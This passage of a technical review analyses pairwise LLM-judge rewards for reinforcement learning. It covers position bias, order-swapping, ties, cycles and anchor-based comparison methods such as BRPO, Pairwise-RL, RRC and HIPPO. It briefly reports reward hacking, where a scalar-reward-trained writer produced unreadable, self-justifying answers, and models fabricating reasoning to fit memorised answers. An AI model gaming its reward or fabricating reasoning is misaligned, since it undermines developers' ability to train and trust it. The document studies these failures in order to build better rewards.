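*Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) goes beyond two orders and averages each pair's score over the original prompt and three rearranged versions, which would take 112 calls to compare every pair among eight rollouts. Predicting from the first call which verdicts would flip in the other order might make some of the second calls unnecessary.

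Removal is exact when the judge sees both orders because changing the list no longer changes the set of prompts. *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* (2024) gives the formula for averaged probabilities. If $p_{ij}$ is the probability that the judge prefers $i$ to $j$ when $i$ comes first, then

$$\tilde{p}_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(p_{ij} + 1 - p_{ji}\right)$$

and $\tilde{p}_{ij} + \tilde{p}_{ji} = 1$ whatever the bias.

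### The sensitivity that averaging does not restore

In the logistic model from the previous section, the judge prefers an answer that is better by $d$ with probability $\sigma(d+b)$ when it comes first and $\sigma(d-b)$ when it comes second. The averaged preference is

$$m(d) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\sigma(d+b) + \sigma(d-b)\right]$$

For equally good answers this is exactly ½, so the lean towards one position is gone. The slope at that point, which measures the response to a small improvement, is the factor $q(1-q)$ from the previous section, because $\sigma$ is equally steep at $b$ and $-b$:

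$$m'(0) = \sigma(b)\,(1-\sigma(b))$$

An unbiased judge has a slope of ¼. The share that survives is therefore

$$k = 4\,\sigma(b)\,(1-\sigma(b)) = 1 - \tanh^2(b/2)$$

This is 42% for $b = 2$ and 7% for $b = 4$. With $b = 4$, the judge picks the first of two equally good answers 98% of the time. Slightly improving one answer hardly changes the verdict in either order, so the average over both orders stays near ½.

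The loss shrinks as the gap grows. With $b = 4$, an answer that is better by 4 gets an average of 0.75, compared with 0.98 from an unbiased judge. An answer that is better by 8 gets 0.99, because it wins in both positions.

A single call in random order has the same expected reward, so the second call does nothing to restore the slope.

### Why rescaling does not help

GRPO's division by the standard deviation enlarges small gaps and noise alike, so what matters is the ratio of one to the other.

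For two nearly equal answers and independent verdicts, the average of the two orders has a variance of $k/8$. A strong bias makes each verdict more predictable, which reduces the noise, but it reduces the effect of quality more. The standard deviation is multiplied by $\sqrt{k}$ and the effect of quality by $k$, so the signal-to-noise ratio is $\sqrt{k}$ times that of an unbiased judge, or 65% of it for $b = 2$ and 27% for $b = 4$. Matching the unbiased judge's ratio would take 2.4 times as many calls for $b = 2$ and 14 times as many for $b = 4$.

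Randomizing the order does worse. Each verdict on two equal answers is then equally likely to favor either one, so its variance is ¼ however strong the bias. The ratio therefore falls by the full factor $k$. Matching an unbiased judge would take 5.7 times as many calls for $b = 2$ and 200 times as many for $b = 4$.

The next table extends the previous section's calculation for eight rollouts of similar quality. It shows how much of the spread in rewards comes from quality.

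| Judge's position bias | One call per pair, random order | Two calls per pair, each in random order | One call in each order |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 53% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (−0.22) | 36% | 53% | 53% |
| GPT-4o-mini (−1.14) | 24% | 38% | 46% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (−4.7) | under 1% | under 1% | 4% |

For a judge with little position bias, swapping the order adds nothing beyond the benefit of a second verdict. For GPT-4o-mini, a second call raises the share by 14 points, and ensuring that this call uses the other order adds 8 more. Neither step fixes Haiku 4.5's verdicts at this level of similarity.

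These figures are based on the assumption that each verdict is an independent draw. A judge at temperature zero mostly gives the same verdict on the same input, so a second call in the same order would help less than the middle column suggests, and a call in the swapped order would have a larger advantage over it.

### Averaging log-odds instead

The loss arises because the developer averages probabilities rather than log-odds. The log-odds in the two orders are $d+b$ and $d-b$, which average to exactly $d$. The *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) proves this for any number of options, if the score behind each choice is the sum of a term for the option and a term for its position. The report notes that this additive model is an approximation, and earlier measurements showed some judges favouring different positions on different benchmarks.

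Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), whose method *DIAL* combines judges' verdicts with human ones, add that averaged probabilities generally don't fit any single set of scores, even when the judge's underlying preferences do. Suppose A is better than B by 1, B is better than C by 1, and $b = 2$. The averaged preferences are 0.61 for A over B, 0.61 for B over C and 0.74 for A over C. The corresponding log-odds are 0.45, 0.45 and 1.05, but a single set of scores would make the third equal the sum of the first two, 0.90. Averaging still ranks the answers in the same order, because $m$ always rises with $d$.

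Averaging log-odds requires access to the verdict token's probabilities, which are often close to 0 or 1 after the judge has written out its reasoning. If a judge gives A a probability of 0.9999 in one order and 0.0003 in the other, averaging the log-odds gives A 0.63. If the lower figure were 0.00003, A would get 0.35. The winner would therefore depend on the exact size of a tiny probability, which is only weakly related to quality. Averaging the probabilities gives about 0.5 in both cases.

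### How much real judges lose

In *OSCAR*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in existing evaluation data. In one dataset, 18 judges compared answers from 45 models. The researchers estimated each judge's position bias on 594 questions. On 198 others, they estimated its sensitivity, which is how strongly its log-odds respond to a difference in quality, with and without a term for position. Leaving out the term lowered the sensitivity estimate for 14 of 15 judges. The reduction closely followed $k$, with a correlation of 0.99 between the logarithms of the observed and predicted ratios.

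Liu and colleagues also averaged the verdicts from matched orders. The median judge then had 93% of the sensitivity estimated with a position term, but Llama-4-Scout had 54% and gemma-3n-E4B 71%. The median is somewhat flattering because it covers 15 judges and excludes three for which the original test gave no usable ratio. One of those three, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, picked the first answer in more than 99% of its swapped comparisons.

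Their correction, also called OSCAR, keeps a record of which answer came first and fits

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \gamma_k(s_a - s_b) + \beta_k + \text{length term} + \text{family term}$$

where $p$ is the probability that judge $k$ picks the first answer $a$ over the second answer $b$, the $s$ are quality scores, $\gamma_k$ is the judge's sensitivity and $\beta_k$ its position bias. The other terms cover differences in length and a preference for answers from the judge's own model family. On four datasets, adding the position term to a model with only scores and sensitivities reduced the prediction error on unseen questions (log loss) by 14% to 23%. On MT-Bench, the fit without it ranked Claude-v1 above GPT-4, and the fit with it put GPT-4 first, in agreement with human votes.

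A model of this kind doesn't strictly need both orders. *DIAL* shows that the bias can be separated from quality if the comparisons connect all the answers and contain at least one loop in which the order effects don't cancel. A group of three or more rollouts judged once in list order meets both conditions, because the order effects around every triple sum to $b$. *Generalised Probabilistic Modelling and Improved Uncertainty Estimation in Comparative LLM-as-a-judge* (2025) calls the fitted term a home advantage and treats it as an alternative to the second call. A developer could estimate the bias from many groups and keep to 28 calls per group.

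If one judge has seen every pair in both orders, the correction changes less than these results suggest. Fitting the scores with only a position term and no penalty makes each rollout's expected number of wins equal its actual number. A rollout with more wins therefore always gets a higher score, so the fit ranks rollouts as a plain win rate would and can change only the spacing between them. The correction is more useful when each pair appears in only one order, or when several judges with different biases split the comparisons. Liu and colleagues tested it on rankings of whole models, each with many comparisons, and not on rewards for single rollouts.

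*LCES* (2025) had older models compare essays in pairs, then turned the comparisons into numerical grades. Correcting for position changed the agreement with human graders by between −0.006 and +0.026, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Mistral-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, two small judges, gained the most, and GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse on both of the study's datasets.

### Biases that move with the answer

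Swapping corrects for position bias because a developer can change an answer's position without changing the answer. It doesn't correct for bias toward length or formatting, because these stay the same in both positions. According to *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), it is impossible to tell from comparisons alone whether a judge prefers the longer answer because it is better or because it is longer. Any statistical correction for length therefore has to assume how much of the preference is bias.

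In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges pairs with the same content, one version in plain prose and the other in markdown, the notation for headings and bullet points. On a scale from −1 to 1, where zero means no preference, the judges favoured markdown by 0.10 to 0.76. Judging each pair in both orders changed these scores by no more than 0.06. A model trained on such verdicts could therefore learn to add bullet points even if the developer balances the order.

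### Is a tie the right reward for an unresolved pair?

An average of 0.5 can mean that the judge rated two answers equal in both orders, or that it strongly preferred a different answer in each order. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *What Proves You Wrong*, object to averaging for this reason. Their judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared 1,200 pairs of research proposals from four models in both orders. They call the 950 pairs in which the same proposal won both times order-stable, and the other 250, including any with a tie in either order, order-sensitive. They use only the stable pairs for the ranking and report the others separately as comparisons that the judge can't resolve.

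A developer can keep this information and still average. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for coding agents, takes half the difference between the scores in the two orders as the stable preference, and half their sum as the part due to order. The order part was at most 0.04 in the paper's two checks, but those figures are averages over tasks, so order effects in opposite directions on different tasks could have cancelled out.

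A flip is no evidence of which answer is better, so without other evidence, half a win each is the fair estimate. In the logistic model, the chance that the judge picks the answer shown first both times is $\sigma(b+d)\,\sigma(b-d)$, which stays the same if $d$ changes sign. The same holds for picking the answer shown second both times.

Wang and colleagues' data partly support this. Counting all 250 order-sensitive pairs as ties left the ranking of the four models unchanged in every one of 10,000 resamples. But each model took part in 600 comparisons, so those with consistent verdicts could be enough to determine the ranking. Between the top two models, 36% of pairs were order-sensitive, compared with 8% between the best and the worst. Rollouts from a single model are more like the top two models than the best and the worst, and each pair of rollouts is compared only once.

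Soumik tested the tie rule against human preferences on 400 MT-Bench pairs and about 200 pairs from LLMBar, a benchmark in which the worse answer has superficially attractive features.

| Judge | MT-Bench, one order | MT-Bench, both orders | LLMBar, one order | LLMBar, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 83.5% | 76.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 74.0% | 70.0% |
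| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 73.4% | 62.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 66.5% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 80.0% | 78.5% |

All five judges scored slightly higher on MT-Bench and lower on LLMBar when disagreement between the two orders counted as a tie. Soumik concludes that this rule discards correct verdicts when one answer is clearly better. LLMBar's scoring overstates the harm for rewards, because every pair has a better answer and a tie always counts as wrong. When a judge's verdict flips with the order, a single call is right in one of the two orders, so it scores half a point on average. A tie scores zero on the benchmark, but as a reward it gives that half point every time.

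A more serious objection is that the responses in an unresolved pair may differ in quality in a way that a better procedure would detect. Soumik also had the judges reason step by step and rate five criteria before deciding, again in both orders. For Claude Sonnet 4 on MT-Bench, ties fell from 32.8% to 12.5% of pairs, and agreement with humans rose from 58.8% to 69.5%. The same model could apparently resolve many of the pairs it had previously tied.

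In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) found that judges can also miss real differences in quality when given stricter instructions rather than swapped orders. The instructions were meant to stop judges from rewarding answers that merely look well sourced. The central test had 100 pairs in which both answers were correct but one left out or weakened a step in the evidence. Two annotators both preferred the complete answer in 91 of them. When instructed to put correctness first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the complete answer 71.5% of the time and called a tie the other 28.5%. Under the strictest instructions, which required ties, GPT-5.5 picked it only 2% of the time.

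The same judges were still at least 93% accurate when one answer was plainly wrong, so a check on easy pairs would have missed the problem. A two-step procedure that strips out the citation formatting but keeps the evidence, then compares the answers, brought the three commercial judges back to 97–100% accuracy, but it cost more than five times as much as a single call.

It is therefore reasonable to count two conflicting verdicts as half a win, but the conflict isn't evidence that the answers are equally good. In the study on predicting flips, the small judges often changed their verdicts on JudgeBench, where every pair has a correct answer.

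Ties also cause a problem when GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If all 28 pairs in a group of eight tie, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, which is better than learning from the list order. But if 27 pairs tie and one has a winner, the win rates are 0.57 for the winner, 0.43 for the loser and 0.5 for the other six. Dividing by the standard deviation turns these small differences into advantages of +2, −2 and zero, so the whole update comes from one pair of verdicts that may have agreed by chance. A developer who records the number of order-sensitive pairs could shrink or skip the update for such groups. These studies concern evaluation, so they don't show whether that would improve a trained model.

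### Symmetric verdicts can still be cyclic

Judging each pair in both orders can leave a cycle intact, because the condition $\tilde{p}_{ij} + \tilde{p}_{ji} = 1$ applies to each pair separately and a cycle involves at least three pairs. Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 0.8 in either order. It has no position bias, so it passes every swap test that compares those probabilities. Averaging the two orders leaves the probabilities unchanged, and all three rollouts get an expected win rate of 0.5.

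Averaging can even create a cycle. In the example below, the judge's preferences form a ranking in each order, but their average does not.

| Preference | Earlier-listed answer first | Later-listed answer first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| B over C | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| C over A | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.65 |

With the earlier-listed answer first, the ranking is A, B, C. With the later-listed answer first, it is B, C, A. Averaged over both orders, the judgments favour A over B, B over C and C over A. This requires a bias that differs from pair to pair, since order here affects every pair except B and C. As the previous section noted, a constant bias in the logistic model can't produce such a cycle.

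## What does comparing every rollout with a common anchor fix?

Comparing every rollout with the same anchor, always shown in the same position, stops position bias from favouring one rollout over another. It also rules out cycles in the ranking. But the rewards depend on the choice of anchor, and one comparison per rollout gives much less information about quality than comparing every pair.

In the earlier example, rollouts A, B, C and D have quality 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the judge picks the answer it reads first unless the second is better by at least 2. Suppose B is the anchor and the judge compares it with the others in both orders. A and C each differ from B by only 1, so the verdict flips when the order is swapped, and each gets half a win. D loses twice. A and C get the same reward, although the judge would have preferred A to C in both orders if it had compared them directly.

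The table gives the rewards for each choice of anchor, with the anchor itself counted as half a win.

| Anchor, judged in both orders | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average of the four | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.25 |

No single anchor separates all four rollouts. The average ranks them correctly because it includes every pair.

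If the judge sees each pair in only one order, the result also depends on the anchor's position. When the judge always reads B first, A, C and D all get zero. If B counts as half a win, GRPO then gives B an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others −0.58, so training favours B only because it was the anchor. When the judge always reads B second, A and C beat B, and D loses to it.

### Where the anchor comes from

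Taking the anchor from the group of rollouts itself requires the least extra compute. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, trained a creative-writing model with Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization (BRPO), which picks one rollout at random as the anchor and compares the others with it. A developer can also run each comparison in both orders, which doubles the number of judge calls.

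*A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (Xu, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) describes Pairwise-RL, a ByteDance method that compares each new answer with what the researchers call a ground truth. This is an answer from the model itself, not from an expert. Before reinforcement learning begins, the model samples several answers and a pointwise reward model picks the best one. The judge then compares each new answer with it in both orders, and the reward is the average of the two probabilities that the new answer is better.

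In RRC, Wang and colleagues sample several anchors per prompt from a fixed reference model. A rollout's reward is proportional to the number of anchors it beats. *To Reason or to Fabricate* (Lin, Zhang and Feng, 2026) introduces HIPPO, which uses deliberately flawed answers as anchors.

| Anchor | Main assumption | Calls for 8 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Random rollout, one order (BRPO) | A random rollout can separate the others | 7 |
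| Random rollout, both orders | The same | 14 |
| Best answer from the starting model, both orders (Pairwise-RL) | It stays close enough in quality as the model improves | 16 |
| Eight answers from a fixed model (RRC) | They differ enough to separate the rollouts | 64 |
| Eight flawed answers, both orders (HIPPO) | Their flaw is the one the reward should punish | up to 128 |
| None: every pair, one order | The judge can compare similar rollouts | 28 |
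| None: every pair, both orders | The same | 56 |

With one anchor, the number of judge calls grows in proportion to the size of the group, while comparing every pair makes it grow with the square. For sixteen rollouts, BRPO needs 15 calls and comparing every pair needs 120. Using several anchors can cancel the saving. By RRC's formulas, anchors save calls in a group of eight rollouts only if there are three or fewer anchors, but RRC's main experiments used eight anchors.

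### What a single comparison leaves out

Comparing every pair in a group of eight rollouts takes 28 judge calls and gives each rollout seven results. Using the same 28 calls to compare rollouts with outside anchors would give each rollout only three or four, because each call would count towards one rollout's reward instead of two.

The earlier calculation for eight similar rollouts shows what this costs. When an unbiased judge compared every pair once, about 36% of the spread in rewards came from quality. With anchors of average quality, the share depends on the number of comparisons per rollout:

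| Comparisons per rollout | Total calls | Share of spread due to quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6% |
| 2 | 16 | 11% |
| 4 | 32 | 20% |
| 8 | 64 | 33% |
| 16 | 128 | 50% |

So for rollouts this similar, 64 calls with eight anchors give slightly less information than 28 calls between rollouts. A single anchor takes only eight calls, but the results are very noisy. If four rollouts beat the anchor and four lose, GRPO gives the winners an advantage of +1 and the losers −1, even if chance decided most of the comparisons.

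### Why the ranking has no cycles

Comparing every rollout with a common anchor gives each one a score, and scores can always be ranked. The judge never compares the other rollouts with one another, so its verdicts cannot contradict that ranking, though its preferences may be as cyclic as before.

Suppose the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, regardless of which it reads first. With A as the anchor, C wins and B loses, so the ranking is C, A, B. With B as the anchor, the ranking is A, B, C, and with C it is B, C, A. Each ranking contradicts the judge's preference between the two responses that the developer didn't compare. With A as the anchor, for example, C ranks above B, although the judge prefers B to C.

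Win rates from all three comparisons would produce no update. Comparing the rollouts with a single anchor gives advantages of +1.22, 0 and −1.22. The resulting update is full-sized even though the three comparisons don't establish a ranking, and its direction depends on the choice of anchor.

If hidden quality scores explain the judge's preferences, a better rollout is more likely to beat any given anchor. Changing the anchor therefore changes the spacing between expected rewards but not their order. Choosing the anchor at random is also fair on average, because a rollout's expected result against a random member of the group increases with its win rate over all pairs. However, each update is noisier than it would be if the judge compared every pair.

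A fixed set of anchors can prevent the oscillations that Chen and colleagues found in their analysis of IPO, because none of the opponents come from the current model. But the anchors then determine which answer training favours. If they all resemble B in the cycle above, training favours A, even though the judge prefers C to A.

### A fixed position changes the anchor's effective strength

In the logistic model from the section on rewards, rollout $i$ has quality $s_i$, the anchor has quality $s_a$ and $b$ is the judge's bias towards the first position. The chance that the rollout wins is

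$$P(i \succ a) = \begin{cases} \sigma\big(s_i - (s_a - b)\big) & \text{if the rollout comes first} \\ \sigma\big(s_i - (s_a + b)\big) & \text{if the anchor comes first} \end{cases}$$

The bias therefore has the same effect as making the anchor better or worse by $b$. It shifts every rollout's log-odds by the same amount, so it can't change their expected ranking. This supports Reflection's decision to use the same presentation order for all rollouts of a prompt when it trained Beam.

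Fixing the anchor's position doesn't remove the loss of sensitivity, but the developer can offset it by choosing a different anchor. GPT-4o-mini's estimated bias was about −1.14, which favours the second position. If the anchor comes second and is as good as the rollout, the rollout wins 24% of the time, and a small improvement has 73% of the effect it would have with an unbiased judge. If the anchor comes first and is better than the rollouts by 1.14, the bias and the quality gap cancel, so rollouts win half their comparisons and a small improvement has its full effect.

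Judging this stronger anchor in both orders would be worse, because the second order would put it in the favoured position. Rollouts would win only 9% of the comparisons in that order, and the average sensitivity over the two orders would fall to 67% of the unbiased level. Comparing every pair doesn't allow this kind of correction, because the rollouts are compared only with each other.

To offset Claude Haiku 4.5's bias of about −4.7, the anchor would have to be so good that an unbiased judge would prefer it to a typical rollout 99% of the time. This calculation assumes that the bias is constant, which is doubtful. A developer could instead adjust the anchor or its position until rollouts win about half their comparisons.

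Choosing the position at random works poorly with a single anchor, because some rollouts then get the favoured position and others don't. If the judge has GPT-4o-mini's position bias and the answers are equally good, random positions raise the variance of each verdict from 0.18 to 0.25 without making the judge more sensitive. Wang and colleagues choose positions at random in RRC. With eight anchors per rollout, some of the effect of position averages out.

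### A random rollout as the anchor

BRPO doesn't calculate advantages in the usual way. The judge writes a critique and scores both answers from 0 to 10. If $S_i$ is the score of rollout $i$ and $S_{\text{ref}}$ the score of the randomly chosen reference, the advantage is

$$A_i = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } S_i > S_{\text{ref}} \text{ in every vote} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

BRPO doesn't subtract a group mean or divide by a standard deviation. Jia and colleagues argue that this isn't necessary because the expected advantage is already zero. That holds for a single vote if the judge has no position bias and never gives equal scores, since one random rollout then beats another half the time.

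The advantages need not average zero within a particular group. If the reference is the third best of sixteen rollouts and the judge ranks them perfectly, two rollouts get +1 and thirteen get −1. Using several votes also lowers the average, because a rollout has to win all of them to get +1. If the judge tosses a coin between two equally good answers, a rollout judged by two votes gets +1 a quarter of the time and −1 otherwise, so its average advantage is −0.5. Jia and colleagues leave open whether rollouts with conflicting votes should get zero instead.

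To limit the damage from an unusually strong or weak reference, BRPO drops a group if

$$\frac{\left|\sum_i A_i\right|}{G} > 0.6$$

With sixteen rollouts, the filter drops any group split 13 to 3 or more unevenly, which could discard many groups. If the judge ranked all sixteen correctly and the reference itself counted as −1, the filter would drop the group for seven of the sixteen possible references. A noisier judge would produce fewer lopsided groups.

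Jia and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B-Base with BRPO and compared it with a version trained by GRPO on a scalar reward model's scores. On their own writing test, scored by a separate reward model, the starting model got 1.23, the scalar version 2.83 and the BRPO version 3.84. On WritingBench, a public benchmark, the scalar version got 8.87 and the BRPO version 8.29. However, the scalar version's answers had become largely unreadable, and they attribute its WritingBench score to reward hacking. The scalar version also added an average of 417 units of self-justification to its answers, compared with 58 for the BRPO version.

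The difference was smaller when training started from a stronger model. Human raters compared 166 pairs of answers. They preferred the BRPO model in 28 and the scalar-trained model in 18, and judged the other 120 to be ties.

The pairwise judge was less accurate than the scalar reward model on both in-house writing tests, scoring 57.5% against 64.7% on one and 54.8% against 62.8% on the other. Training with it still produced the better writing model, so accuracy on test pairs did not alone determine the outcome. The two training setups differ in the judge, the form of the reward and the training algorithm, so the results don't isolate the effect of a random anchor.

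Another approach uses finer verdicts. In OpenRS, which Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, present, the judge first identifies how a rollout differs from the anchor and writes criteria for that pair. It then gives a verdict $v_k$ from −2 to 2 on each criterion, and the reward is the average weighted by importance $w_k$:

$$s_{i,\text{ref}} = \frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

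This distinguishes a narrow win from a clear one, but the judge can still use different criteria for different rollouts, even when the anchor is the same. Suppose one rollout is slightly more accurate than the anchor and equal in style, and the judge gives accuracy a weight of 3 and style a weight of 1. The rollout's reward is 0.75. If another rollout differs from the anchor only in style, and the judge writes only a style criterion, a clear win gives it a reward of 2.

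### Should the anchor stay fixed while the model improves?

In *Writing-Zero*, Jia and colleagues first considered using a good answer from an earlier training step as the anchor, but rejected the idea because the model soon surpasses it. In the logistic model, once a typical rollout is better than the anchor by 3, it wins 95% of the time, and a further small improvement raises its win rate less than a fifth as much as it would against an equal anchor.

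Wang and colleagues argue the opposite in RRC. Anchors drawn from the current model improve along with it, so the reward for an unchanged answer falls over time. The paper calls this a moving target and derives an extra gradient term from it. GRPO doesn't compute that term because it treats rewards as fixed numbers. It also subtracts the group's mean reward, which cancels any fall that affects the whole group equally. The argument therefore supports fixed anchors under GRPO less strongly than the derivation suggests. RRC includes no training run that changes only the source of the anchors.

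Fixed anchors also have a practical advantage, because the developer can generate and check them before training.

Experiments can partly answer how good a fixed anchor should be. Xu and colleagues trained a small model with Pairwise-RL several times, changing only how they selected the anchor from the starting model's samples. The scores are averages on an internal test of reasoning, math, coding, knowledge, language and instruction following.

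| Anchor | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Worst of 5 samples | 40.1 |
| Single sample | 39.2 |
| Best of 5 | 40.7 |
| Best of 10 | 41.1 |
| Best of 15 | 41.4 |
| Best of 30 | 41.7 |
| Best of 40 | 41.3 |
| Best of 50 | 41.2 |

Stronger anchors helped up to the best of 30 samples. Xu and colleagues suggest that results decline beyond that because the pointwise model that selects the anchor gives less trustworthy top scores when it chooses from more samples. The drop is half a point and the paper gives one score per setting, so it could be chance.

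The worst of five samples worked better as the anchor than a single random sample, so quality alone doesn't explain the results. Xu and colleagues attribute this to stability. A single sample may be good for one prompt and bad for the next, so winning against it doesn't always mean the same thing.

This explanation may matter less for GRPO. Pairwise-RL uses PPO, in which a critic learns to predict rewards across all prompts. Giving the critic the anchor as input raised the reasoning score from 36.8 to 39.5, presumably because an answer's expected reward depends on the anchor it is compared with. GRPO has no critic, but an erratic anchor would still harm training because it would sometimes be too strong or too weak to separate the rollouts.

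Pairwise-RL also benefits from automatically giving less weight to prompts whose answers already beat the anchor almost every time. The rewards for these answers bunch near 1, so PPO makes only small updates. GRPO would undo this weighting by dividing the small reward differences by an equally small standard deviation.

On a larger, 70-billion-parameter model, Pairwise-RL scored 52.3 on the internal tests, compared with 50.9 for ordinary PPO. Results on public benchmarks were mixed. The score rose from 52.1 to 55.1 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, but fell from 47.4 to 45.9 on the coding test LiveCodeBench. The two methods also use different reward models, so the anchor may not account for these changes.

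Another reason to take anchors from the starting model, according to Xu and colleagues, is that they resemble the answers produced during training, which should make the judge more reliable. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) offers related evidence from using a judge's comparative verdicts as rewards. A judge trained on answers from the model being trained worked better than one trained on other answers, and better than a larger judge without such training. An anchor very unlike the rollouts may therefore be a poor choice even if it is an excellent answer.

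### One anchor or several?

RRC tests three kinds of reward, all using the same judge. The baseline is the token-probability reward from the first section, which already uses a single anchor. The second method counts wins over all pairs of rollouts, and the third counts wins against eight fixed anchors. In the versions with voting, the judge repeats each comparison eight times and the majority decides. The all-pairs method with voting also uses a version of the Kemeny rule, explained in the next section, to repair cycles.

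The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter judge and a model that reasons before answering, both based on Llama-3.1-8B from 2024. The number of calls follows from the group size of eight.

| Reward | Judge calls | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench | MATH-500 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, one anchor | 8 | 35.8 | 48.3 | 41.2 | 10.5 h |
| Every pair | 28 | 38.7 | 56.6 | 46.4 | 13.2 h |
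| Eight anchors | 64 | 39.4 | 58.1 | 47.8 | 10.6 h |
| Every pair, eight votes | 224 | 40.0 | 57.8 | 47.4 | 15.2 h |
| Eight anchors, eight votes | 512 | 41.3 | 59.8 | 48.6 | 11.8 h |

Both counting methods clearly beat token probabilities. The gap between the two counting methods is much smaller, and which one scores higher varies. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, comparing every pair scored 36.4 on AlpacaEval 2 and using eight anchors scored 35.8. Voting didn't always help, and it lowered the eight-anchor score from 35.2 to 34.8 when the model answered without reasoning.

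Training with eight anchors took less time than comparing every pair, even though it used 64 judge calls instead of 28. Wang and colleagues credit the anchors' speed to generating them in advance, but that doesn't explain why more calls took less time. The judge ran in parallel with training, so its calls may have added little to the total. A developer who pays for each call would still spend more on eight anchors than on comparing every pair.

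Extra judge calls alone don't explain the gain over the baseline. Wang and colleagues gave the token-probability method as many judge calls as the anchor method and combined the results by majority vote or by averaging the probabilities. With the 3-billion-parameter judge, majority voting scored 32.8 on AlpacaEval 2 and averaging scored 30.1, both below the 35.8 for eight anchors. Averaging also scored below the ordinary baseline's 31.4, which suggests that differences of about a point may be due to chance.

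Repeating a comparison with the same anchor reduces repeat variation, but it takes different anchors to show where a rollout stands relative to other levels of quality. In the example with four rollouts, suppose three outside anchors have quality 0.5, 1.5 and 3.5, and the judge compares each with every rollout in both orders. The first anchor separates B from C, the second A from B, and the third C from D. Across all three, A gets 2.5 wins, B gets 2, C gets 1.5 and D gets 1. These rewards are correctly ranked and equally spaced, which comparing every pair of rollouts in both orders did not achieve. But this method takes 24 calls instead of 12 and depends on having anchors at the right levels.

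Wang and colleagues also varied the number of anchors, using the smaller judge and groups of eight and sixteen. Eight or sixteen anchors gave most of the gain. With 256, performance levelled off or fell slightly, perhaps because so many samples from one model include near-duplicates.

Errors that all the comparisons share could produce the same plateau. If the judge prefers long answers, a long rollout gains an advantage against every anchor, and adding more anchors doesn't average this out. For a group of eight rollouts, 256 anchors would also require 2,048 judge calls per prompt.

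### Anchors with a deliberate flaw

HIPPO is meant to catch cases where a model remembers the answer to a training problem and makes up reasoning to fit it. Checking the final answer misses these cases. To produce examples, Lin and colleagues put the correct answer in the prompt and have the model under training write eight solutions, which serve as the anchors.

The judge compares each rollout that has the correct final answer with all eight anchors in both orders. The rollout gets a score of 1 if its win rate is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. This score has a weight of 0.25 in the reward, while correctness and format each have a weight of 1. When all rollouts in a group are correct and properly formatted, the comparison with the anchors determines the whole update.

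A weak anchor is normally poor at separating good rollouts. HIPPO only needs to separate genuine reasoning from reasoning made up to fit an answer, so an anchor with made-up reasoning can be useful despite its low quality. The current model generates the anchor, so the anchor changes as the model improves.

Lin and colleagues tested HIPPO on Qwen2.5-7B, a 2024 model. They first fine-tuned it on the answers to the training problems, mostly without reasoning, to create the memorisation they wanted to counter. The table gives average accuracy.

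| Training method | Math and general reasoning | Medicine and biology |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers rewarded, no pairwise judge | 54.0 | 53.0 |
| Pref-GRPO | 53.4 | 49.9 |
| HIPPO | 55.5 | 55.4 |

Pref-GRPO, which compares rollouts with one another, did worse than checking answers alone. HIPPO beat it by 2.1 and 5.5 points. The test favors HIPPO because the researchers introduced the same fault that HIPPO's anchors imitate.

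Some of HIPPO's lead over Pref-GRPO may also come from converting the win rate to 0 or 1. When HIPPO used the raw win rate instead, its accuracy on validation questions from the medical dataset MedQA fell from 61.7% to 58.3%. The comparison between the two methods therefore doesn't isolate the anchor's effect.

### Does a flawed anchor make the judge more consistent?

Lin and colleagues also report a lower percentage of non-transitive triples with hinted anchors than with direct comparisons for every judge they tested, but they measured the two percentages differently.

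With direct comparisons, the judge compares all three pairs in a set of three rollouts. With hinted anchors, the set contains two rollouts and one hinted answer, and the judge compares each rollout with the hinted answer but not with the other rollout. Instead of a third judge query, the order of the two rollouts comes from comparing their average scores against the whole set of hinted answers.

This change can lower the rate even if the judge is no more consistent. With only one hinted answer, the rate would be zero because a rollout that beat the hinted answer would always score higher than one that lost to it.

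With eight hinted answers, a violation is possible but less likely. Suppose a judge decides every pair by coin toss and never calls a tie, and the hinted answer in the triple is one of the eight used for the scores. Direct comparison gives cycles in 25% of triples. Under HIPPO's protocol, a violation requires one rollout to beat the hinted answer and the other to lose to it, which happens half the time. The loser must also have the higher score over all eight. Both conditions hold in about 11% of triples, or 20% if equal scores also count as a violation.

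Weak anchors can lower the rate further. If every rollout has an 80% chance of beating each hinted answer, both rollouts in a triple usually win, which is compatible with any order between them. The rate falls to about 5%, or 12% counting equal scores, even though the judge in this calculation still can't tell the rollouts apart.

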